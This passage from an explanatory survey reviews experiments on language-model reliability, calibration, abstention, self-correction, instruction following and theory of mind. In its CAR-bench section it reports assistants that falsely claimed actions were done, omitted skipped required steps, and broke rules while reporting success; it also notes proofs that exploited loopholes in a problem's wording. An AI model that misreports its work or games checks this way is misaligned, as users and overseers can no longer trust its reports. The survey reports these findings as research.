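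A language model marks the answers in SaliTrap, so adding sensible tasks would require care with the marking. When Li and colleagues told such a marker about a constraint and then showed it answers to questions that lacked the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

Instructions can sometimes improve a model's accuracy as well as make it more cautious. On Li and colleagues' larger set of 500 questions, GPT-5.4 answered 66% correctly in all ten tries. This rose to 75% when it was told to list the necessary conditions, with gains on questions both with and without a constraint. But the two kinds of question differ in wording as well as in the constraint, so this set provides weaker evidence than CORE-100.

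In Jo's experiments with the car wash problem, an instruction to state the goal helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than extra facts did. When Jo told the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials, compared with none without the instruction. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. When Jo instead told the model what kind of car the user had and that the car was in the driveway, it recommended driving in only six of 20 trials.

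The four steps worked much less well inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials. Jo then placed the same four steps among the 60-odd lines of instructions for a real interview coaching app. The model succeeded in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

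The app's instructions also told the model to lead with specifics, which apparently made it more likely to answer first and reason afterward. In one case it began with "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Reasoning that comes after an answer can't improve that answer. Both of Jo's studies use a single question and models from one company. Neither includes a version of the question in which walking is right, so the four steps may partly have made the model favor driving in general.

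### Answering every version correctly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for consistency on elementary tasks with *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

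The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, and they scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, family pass⁴. A model passes a family only if it solves all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

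Some drop is inevitable, since even rare errors add up over several answers. A model that makes four attempts at each of the four variants needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, the model would pass about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is far higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, where the models fail repeatedly, while they answer most of the others correctly every time.

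The individual results show that the score required more than one correct answer per variant. If it required only one, independent errors would give 0.97⁴, or about 89%, which looks closer to the actual average. However, a model that is right 96% of the time would then fail at most 4 × 4% = 16% of the families and pass at least 84%, however its errors were distributed. One of the top five passed only 80.5%.

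A model can answer one kind of simple question perfectly and have persistent trouble with another, so its failures look more like brittleness than random slips. This concentration of errors also limits what users can gain by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which works well against occasional slips but not against an error the model makes most of the time.

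As with SaliTrap, the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The exam's developers kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that people would find the failure absurd. Unlike the car wash question, most of the exam is secret. AI developers can see only 112 of the questions, so their models are less likely to have been trained on the answers.

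The exam also tests common sense less than its name suggests, since only four of the 136 families concern common sense and basic physics. Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. In most of these, models misjudged positions, directions or paths, or miscounted objects. Since 58% of the questions include an image, the error rate on those questions was at least about twice the rate on text-only questions. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual errors than with questions about text and symbols.

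## Experiments on whether systems notice their own errors

Models' errors on simple questions would do less harm if the models marked those answers as doubtful, because users could then check them and rely on the rest. A system can "know what it doesn't know" in four ways, and it can have one of these abilities without the others. It may give confidence figures that match its accuracy, decline to answer when it lacks the answer, find errors in its own finished work, or recognize that a request exceeds its tools or information.

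### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN's developers first tried to treat the numbers in its rules as probabilities and combine them with Bayes' theorem, as most diagnosis programs of the time did. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how they gradually gave this up. They settled on certainty factors instead, with values taken from expert physicians' estimates.

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as follows:

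combined factor = a + b(1 − a)

Suppose one rule gives a certainty factor of 0.6 and another gives 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 below full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, so the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would raise the result to 0.9. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

A certainty factor measures how strongly the rules support a conclusion. Suppose a patient is infected with a bacterium that isn't covered by any rule but is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen. MYCIN's Rule 27 fires and adds "bacteroides, 0.7" to the record, as it would for a real case of bacteroides. A physician can take a low factor as a warning that there was little evidence under the rules, but can't tell from a high factor whether the rules were written for that kind of case. According to *The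 Certainty-Factor Model*, this way of handling uncertainty became standard in rule-based systems, so other programs shared this weakness.

MYCIN could reject words outside its vocabulary, which gave it a crude check on its input. A language model lacks even this check because it accepts almost any input.

### Stated and internal confidence

A language model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to the words of an answer, as distinct from the figure it writes when asked how sure it is. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the internal confidence of large models was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions were good on familiar kinds of questions but less well calibrated on new ones, so they can be brittle too.

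Internal confidence can also recover too quickly after an error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that after a model invented something, its internal uncertainty returned to normal within one token, while the risk of further error persisted up to 23 times longer. Larger models began their answers with fewer errors but deteriorated faster as the answers went on. The figures are for models with up to 14 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

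Companies often withhold their commercial models' internal probabilities, and training on human ratings can distort those probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something nearly impossible to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

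The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so an answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence will score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

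The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, since a model that answers every question correctly with 100% confidence gets the best possible score, 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its stated confidence partly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

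A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each, and scored 0.105. The best models therefore judged their answers about as well as this person did. Both the volunteer and the best models were slightly underconfident on the nearly impossible questions. But one volunteer's results can't show how overconfident people are in general.

### Forecasting success on open problems

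Models are much worse at predicting whether they can solve a problem that nobody has solved. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. On the other 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only nine.

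The forecasts still contained useful information. The model solved two of the 42 problems it had rated between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight it had rated between 80% and 89%. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one would have the higher forecast about 71% of the time. A mathematician could reasonably use the forecasts to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to estimate whether it will succeed.

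Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the list was made. A model that selects the problems it rates most highly will tend to select those it has overrated. A list chosen by mathematicians might have produced a smaller gap. Khaitan and colleagues observe that mathematicians also misjudge such problems, sometimes spending years on them without success, but didn't measure human forecasts for comparison.

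### Declining to answer

A well-calibrated model can still do harm if it answers every question and nobody asks how sure it is. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure. They gave 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without search tools. They told the models to answer only if confident, and that no answer was better than a wrong one. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

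Only three models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, that rate was only 26%, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly.

Later results show how much has changed. The percentages of wrong answers in the table follow from the published accuracies, scores and error rates.

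| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it knew more, not because it was more willing to decline. Much of Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the current version of the test also comes from knowledge, and it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time, whereas The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions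 don't explain the improvement.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current test, at 8%. A model could achieve such a rate by refusing nearly every question, including those it would have answered correctly, so the rate is informative only together with accuracy.

Maxime Griot and colleagues reported in January 2025 that 12 language models failed to recognize the limits of their knowledge on medical exam questions, and answered confidently even when none of the options was correct. Specialized training doesn't reliably help. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, declined to answer more often than the original, but specialized versions of Mistral made up more answers than the general version did.

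### Whether larger models are less reliable

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided questions. Larger models with more post-training did so less often and gave many more answers that looked sensible but were wrong, including some that human checkers overlooked. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

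The trend toward fewer refusals and more errors does not hold for the best current models. Claude Fable 5.2 gets far more questions right than the models of 2025 and far fewer wrong, and Gemini 4 seldom answers when it doesn't know. The trend therefore reflected how developers trained models at the time, which fits the argument about scoring that rewards guessing. Larger models still do not always decline more reliably. In the Qwen 3 family, *PhantomBench* found that reliability generally improved with size up to 14 billion weights, but the version with 32 billion invented far more answers. The largest Llama 3 model in the test showed the same reversal.

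The finding about easy questions has held up better. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that almost every leading model made mistakes on almost every simple test, even after researchers had removed faulty and ambiguous questions. The best models of late 2026 make fewer mistakes, but they still fail repeatedly on some families of easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

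### Finding errors in finished work

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and the reviews lowered their accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

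A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest case, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

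blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 20% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct the errors, since they did so when the errors appeared to be someone else's.

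Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and may have lacked the information needed to detect the rest. Passing a model's work to a second copy of the same model may therefore catch some errors, but probably not most.

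Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did better with their own errors than with a user's. Tsui traced the difference to training data. The sample answers used to train ordinary chatbots typically almost never contain words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished answers to ones that change course. In two collections produced by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on about 5,300 examples of this kind, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it had apparently learned to check its work in general.

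Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the untrained models by 89%. But every problem in the test contains an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, as GPT-4 did in Huang's experiment.

Reasoning training has improved only some kinds of self-knowledge. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting and changed little at high effort. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 study of unanswerable questions, which found that reasoning training can make models less willing to decline to answer. Learning to keep working toward an answer may help a model correct its steps but make it worse at recognizing when no answer exists.

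Tools help in a different way, by supplying evidence of an error from outside the model, as when a program fails to run or Lean rejects a proof step. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was badly overconfident about which conjectures it could solve, but Lean checked the proofs it produced. However, Lean does not check whether a statement matches what people meant. Two of the model's 11 solutions after the forecasts exploited the wording's missing conditions, and Khaitan and colleagues did not count them as successes.

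### Requests that exceed a system's tools

Tools also create a new kind of confident error, in which a model says it has done something it hasn't. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests for this with a simulated car assistant that has 58 tools, such as one for opening a window, and 19 rules to follow. Another language model plays the driver. Some tasks are ordinary requests. In others, the researchers removed a tool, setting or piece of information that the task requires, and the assistant passes only if it acknowledges that it can't do what the driver wants. A third group contains ambiguous requests, which the assistant should resolve by checking the driver's stored preferences or, if that doesn't help, by asking.

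In one task, the driver wants the sunroof half open. The rules allow this only if the sunshade is also open, but the tool for moving the sunshade is missing. The assistant opened the sunroof anyway and told the driver that the sunshade was fully open.

The table shows how often five of the systems succeeded on all three of their attempts at a task.

| | Ordinary request | Missing tool or information | Ambiguous request |
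|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 59% | 41% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 48% | 32% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at ordinary requests but trailed GPT-5 when something was missing, so skill at a task doesn't ensure that a model will notice when the task is impossible. GPT-5 failed 26% of the impossible tasks on a single attempt and failed 40% of them at least once in three attempts. The project's website uses the three-attempt figure when it says that the best model "hallucinates 40% of the time". In a check of GPT-5's results, mistakes by the simulated driver were the only cause of failure on eight of the 90 impossible tasks.

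Comparing the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash shows most clearly what reasoning adds. It helped with ordinary and impossible requests but not with ambiguous ones. GPT-5 also reasoned before acting, yet about 90% of its failures on ambiguous requests came from acting or asking before it had gathered the available information. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were also dishonest in different ways. GPT-4.1 often reported actions it had never carried out, while GPT-5 more often left out that it had skipped a required step, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof, which a driver would find harder to detect.

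Newer models do better, and written guidance helps them further. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 73.5% of the impossible tasks and averaged 59.9% across the three kinds of task. They then had a language model compare successful and failed attempts and write short guides to particular operations, which the assistant consulted as needed. The average rose to 94.5%, but on the same tasks used to develop the guides. On 30 hidden tasks, the guides raised the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50% to 70%.

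The guides may have taught the assistant more about how this car works than about how to recognize its own limits. For example, the rules require the fan to be at level 2 before the windshield defroster goes on. Without the guides, GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster although the fan control was missing, and reported success. With a guide to defrosting, it noticed the missing control and declined. Such guides are useful for a product with a fixed set of functions, but they are also a return to writing down knowledge for one narrow field. The lower score on hidden tasks suggests that they don't cover everything.

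## Experiments on instructing and correcting a system

When a system doesn't notice its own mistake, someone else has to point it out, and the correction has to change what the system does. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, made this a test of common sense. He defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows.

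McCarthy proposed a program, the Advice Taker, that people could improve by making statements to it, even if they knew little about how it worked inside. Programmers normally give a computer a sequence of commands, whose effect depends heavily on their order. McCarthy thought statements of fact would be easier to add later, because the program could combine them with its existing knowledge.

In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has premises stating that the car is at home, that people can walk around the home and drive around the county, and that driving requires being where the car is. It should deduce that the person must walk to the car and then drive. The argument uses 17 premises, and McCarthy expected all of them except the goal and the person's location to be in the program's memory already. He gave only a partial account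 of how the program would find them. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that some of the premises were false. For instance, if "at" means "right next to", the rule that links "at the desk" and "at home" would eventually put everything next to everything else.

The program in the example would also have trouble if someone told it that the car is at a garage. With ordinary logic, it would then hold that the car is both at the garage and at home. It could accept new facts, but someone would still have to remove the old ones.

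### Teaching MYCIN through dialogue

Changing an expert system usually took two people. A specialist noticed a wrong conclusion, and an engineer found and edited the rule responsible. In the 1970s Randall Davis at Stanford built TEIRESIAS, a program meant to let specialists correct MYCIN without an engineer.

When a specialist rejected one of MYCIN's conclusions, TEIRESIAS displayed the rules behind it step by step until the specialist found one that was wrong or missing. The specialist typed a new rule in simple English, and TEIRESIAS translated it and displayed the translation for approval. It also compared the new rule with similar existing ones. For example, if most rules that identified an organism from the site of the culture and the type of infection also included where the organism had entered the body, TEIRESIAS offered to add that condition.

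A correction made this way was permanent, and anyone could read it. But TEIRESIAS was designed on the assumption that the fault was in the rules, and a specialist could add only the kinds of knowledge MYCIN already used. For example, no new rule could have enabled MYCIN to predict the course of the cholera patient's illness.

As late as 2022, Brachman and Levesque complained that people could not correct self-driving cars by giving them advice. A language model accepts advice in ordinary English, but it may not follow all of it, keep following it throughout a conversation or retain it afterward.

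### Many instructions at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, told 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 particular words, and counted each word as one instruction. When the report had to contain all 500 words, the best model followed 68% of the instructions. The models also favored instructions that came early in the list.

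This limit lasted less than a year. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026). The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the list longer. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half at 2,000.

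Instructions to include particular words are easy to combine, because including one word rarely interferes with including another. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) used a more varied set of 36 requirements, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. She gave 15 models up to 12 compatible requirements at a time. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven requirements it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models fell below that rate with three or fewer requirements.

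Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent of one another, so a model that meets each requirement 90% of the time will meet seven at once only 48% of the time. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct their answers or try five times raised the limit by only one or two requirements. However, the models met even a single requirement only 71% of the time on average, and the test included requirements few people would need, such as writing an essay without the letter "e". The results therefore don't mean that GPT-5.5 can follow only six ordinary instructions.

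In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested more typical instructions about format, length and content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of them when given one at a time and 60% when given 20 at once. GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 20%. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the researchers combined instructions at random and some contradicted each other, such as writing at most 50 words and writing at least 150. But the models also broke instructions without warning. In one case, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to write its answer in JSON, a data format, which made four of the other seven instructions impossible to follow. The user received no error message. A person given such a list would probably ask which instructions mattered most.

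Recent tests give only limited support to the common belief that telling a model *not* to do something backfires. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had small open models describe a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. Without the ban in the prompt, the models avoided the forbidden words in only 25% to 34% of their descriptions. With the ban, Gemma 3 4B avoided them 98.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 92.3%, although the latter fell to 72.2% with its reasoning turned off. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o followed a ban on particular words 95% of the time and a ban on commas every time, but it wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time.

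### Instructions spread over a conversation

People rarely state everything they want in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers models' performance by splitting tasks across several messages. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will arrive at three hours, and may then build on that answer instead of starting again.

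Splitting the instructions over several messages lowered performance by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their normal performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause. The models' best attempts got 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models tended to make assumptions about missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it.

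On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the original message and 59% with the split version. Repetition raised the 59% to 65% when every message included all the earlier ones, and to 77% when the user restated everything at the end. In practice, though, a program can't predict which message will be the last.

Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and that the loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost just 10% to 20%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused four of the six kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 95% of them from a single message but 61% when they were split across messages. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on programming, but from 94% to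 43% on database queries. Its programming result shows that a language model can handle a split task well, which is evidence against the failure being built into the design.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when users change their minds. In one example, a user is buying four bags of something for $300, considers buying two for $150, and then decides to stay with four, so the answer should still be $300. The table gives average accuracy for eight models.

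| | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| No change proposed | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| User proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| User proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Rejecting a proposal reduced performance more than accepting one, although a rejection left the task unchanged. In about 60% of the new errors that followed a rejection, the answer included the rejected content. Even two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered accuracy over several messages to 51.0%.

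The size of the loss depends heavily on the test. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in conversations where a simulated user made six changes, each time adding details, revising them or switching to a related task. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on school math problems, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing real software. When the only changes were two additions of detail, it still solved 96% of the math problems. Switching tasks did the most harm, lowering GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries from 80% to 65%. Restating the user's current wishes in every message brought it back to 75%, so losing track of what the user wants explains much of the loss, but not all of it. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found an average loss of only 12% when models could look up documents to answer split questions.

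Simulated users are more orderly than real ones. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on later ones. The follow-up questions may have been harder, and the test had no single-message version to rule this out. Long tasks also carry the risk that an agent will break standing instructions partway through, as some have in real use.

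### Where a correction is stored

A new rule in MYCIN applied to every later patient. What happens to a correction given to a language model depends on where it ends up:

- The *context window* is the text that the model can take into account when it writes an answer, including the current conversation. A correction there takes effect at once but disappears when the conversation ends.
- *Stored notes* are files or database entries outside the model. Software can copy them into the context window of a later conversation, but a note has no effect if nothing retrieves it.
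- The *weights* hold what the model learned in training. A correction there applies to every conversation without taking up any of the context window, but people can't easily read it or undo it.

### Whether an edited fact carries through

Developers can change weights by training the model further, but researchers have also tried to edit single facts directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called ROME, which treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. Let k be the pattern of activity that reaches the layer when the model processes the subject of a fact, and let v be the pattern that would lead to the new answer. The method replaces the layer's weights W with:

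W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ ÷ (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the model now produces the new answer. The vector u is k adjusted to disturb other facts as little as possible.

In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested whether such edits also change a model's answers to related questions. Suppose an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. When asked who the prime minister is, the edited model answers "Rishi Sunak". When asked who is married to the prime minister, it should now answer "Akshata Murty", but it may well still name Carrie Johnson. The edit changed the response to one pattern of activity, and nothing in the formula updates other answers that depend on the same fact.

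The best editing methods made GPT-J, a model from 2021, reproduce more than 90% of the new facts. But it then correctly answered fewer than 10% of the questions that depended on them, compared with about 43% before the edits. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it did better, but its accuracy stayed below 20%. The success rate for reproducing the facts may also be inflated. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues reported that this rate fell from about 97% to 38.5% under more realistic conditions, partly because earlier tests had fed the models pieces of the correct answer.

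Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that putting a new fact in the context window worked better than the editing methods they tested. By McCarthy's standard, language models therefore showed more common sense about a fact in their context than about the same fact inserted into their weights. The reversal curse shows the same difference between facts in context and facts in weights.

### Learning without forgetting

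Further training can teach a network more than single facts, but it tends to damage what the network has already learned. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the attempt to keep adding knowledge without it. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all its weights in the ordinary way, but by 11% when they updated only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts.

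Another approach trains the model's weights by using its skill with text in the context window. Chen and colleagues gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a clean statement of what the user currently wanted, and gave another copy, the student, the whole conversation, including rejected and outdated proposals. They then adjusted the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. Across four open models, average accuracy in conversations rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported that a similar method, in which the teacher receives a worked demonstration, let a model learn several skills in succession with much less forgetting than ordinary training.

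These results suggest that forgetting depends on the training method and isn't inevitable in neural networks. But progress is uneven. One of Chen and colleagues' models, Qwen3-8B, got worse at math problems with a rejected proposal, falling from 38% to 23%, even though its training included such conversations. The methods also rely on examples that developers select and check in advance, whereas a user may correct a model once and expect the correction to last.

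### Whether the weights need to change

Some developers doubt that models need to learn in this way. They can instead put a lot of text in the context window, keep notes between conversations and retrain the model every few months. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered models with context windows of a million tokens. The editing experiments support this view, since models used new facts better when given them as text than when their weights were edited. Notes are also easier to inspect and delete than edited weights. And a provider has good reason not to let one user's correction, which may be wrong or malicious, alter a model that millions of people share.

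The best models also cope fairly well with long histories. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants could still use earlier evidence in a very long conversation, and again after software had condensed the conversation. GPT-5 succeeded in every condition on 76 of 100 questions, while the open models' performance fell by 43% or more. Models use notes less dependably than the size of their context windows might suggest. On Letta's *Context-Bench*, which tests how well models find and use information in files, the top score in February 2026 was 83%.

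The reply is therefore strong for facts that a model can look up, but weaker for skills and habits. An employee whose manager has corrected the same kind of mistake several times usually stops making it, without rereading the corrections before each task. An assistant that depends on notes has to find the right ones every time, even in situations that their writers didn't anticipate. Retraining can instill habits, but the developer decides when to retrain and which examples to use.

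Adding more text can also make matters worse. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a model may act on a discarded plan just because it is still in the context window. If an assistant's notes contain both "the car is at home" and "the car is at the garage", the assistant has much the same problem as the Advice Taker, and a person or a program has to delete the outdated note.

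## Experiments on social understanding and conduct

A model can follow an instruction exactly and still misjudge the person who gave it. Social alignment is too broad for a single test, but researchers have measured four parts of it: working out what people believe and want, checking for mutual understanding, judging conduct by people's norms, and serving a person's interests even when flattery would please them more.

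### The dispute over false beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to track other people's beliefs and wishes theory of mind. In their classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket can tell Sally's belief apart from the facts.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 handled stories about false beliefs about as well as nine-year-olds. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model correctly expected her to believe the label. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details of the stories. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. When Sam had filled the bag and written the false label herself, the figure was 87%.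 Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score. He gave the analogy of a machine that answers 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, and so has probably memorized its answers.

According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of his 40 tasks. But the final version of his paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used stricter scoring. To pass a task, a model had to solve eight scenarios, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%, which matched the performance of six-year-olds.

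*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and irony. It did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but 757 people also failed half of those, so they were not as trivial as Ullman had assumed. Some errors may also have had little to do with understanding minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models made far fewer mistakes once the researchers spelled out physical implications, such as what a person can see through a transparent bag.

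GPT-4's one weak result in the main comparison had a different cause. The model could make the right inference but usually didn't give it as its answer. In a typical story, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible, not realizing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't include that information. But it was right every time when asked whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not.

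### How a model solves a false-belief story

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that one side of the debate over theory of mind in these models was asking whether they give the same answers as people, while the other was asking whether they reach those answers in the same way. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot would pass the mirror test of self-recognition without recognizing itself.

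Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the second question in two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied a single head's output from one version of a story into another and measured how much the answer changed. One group of heads detected whether a character's belief still matched the facts. A group in later layers then retrieved the old or new location accordingly.

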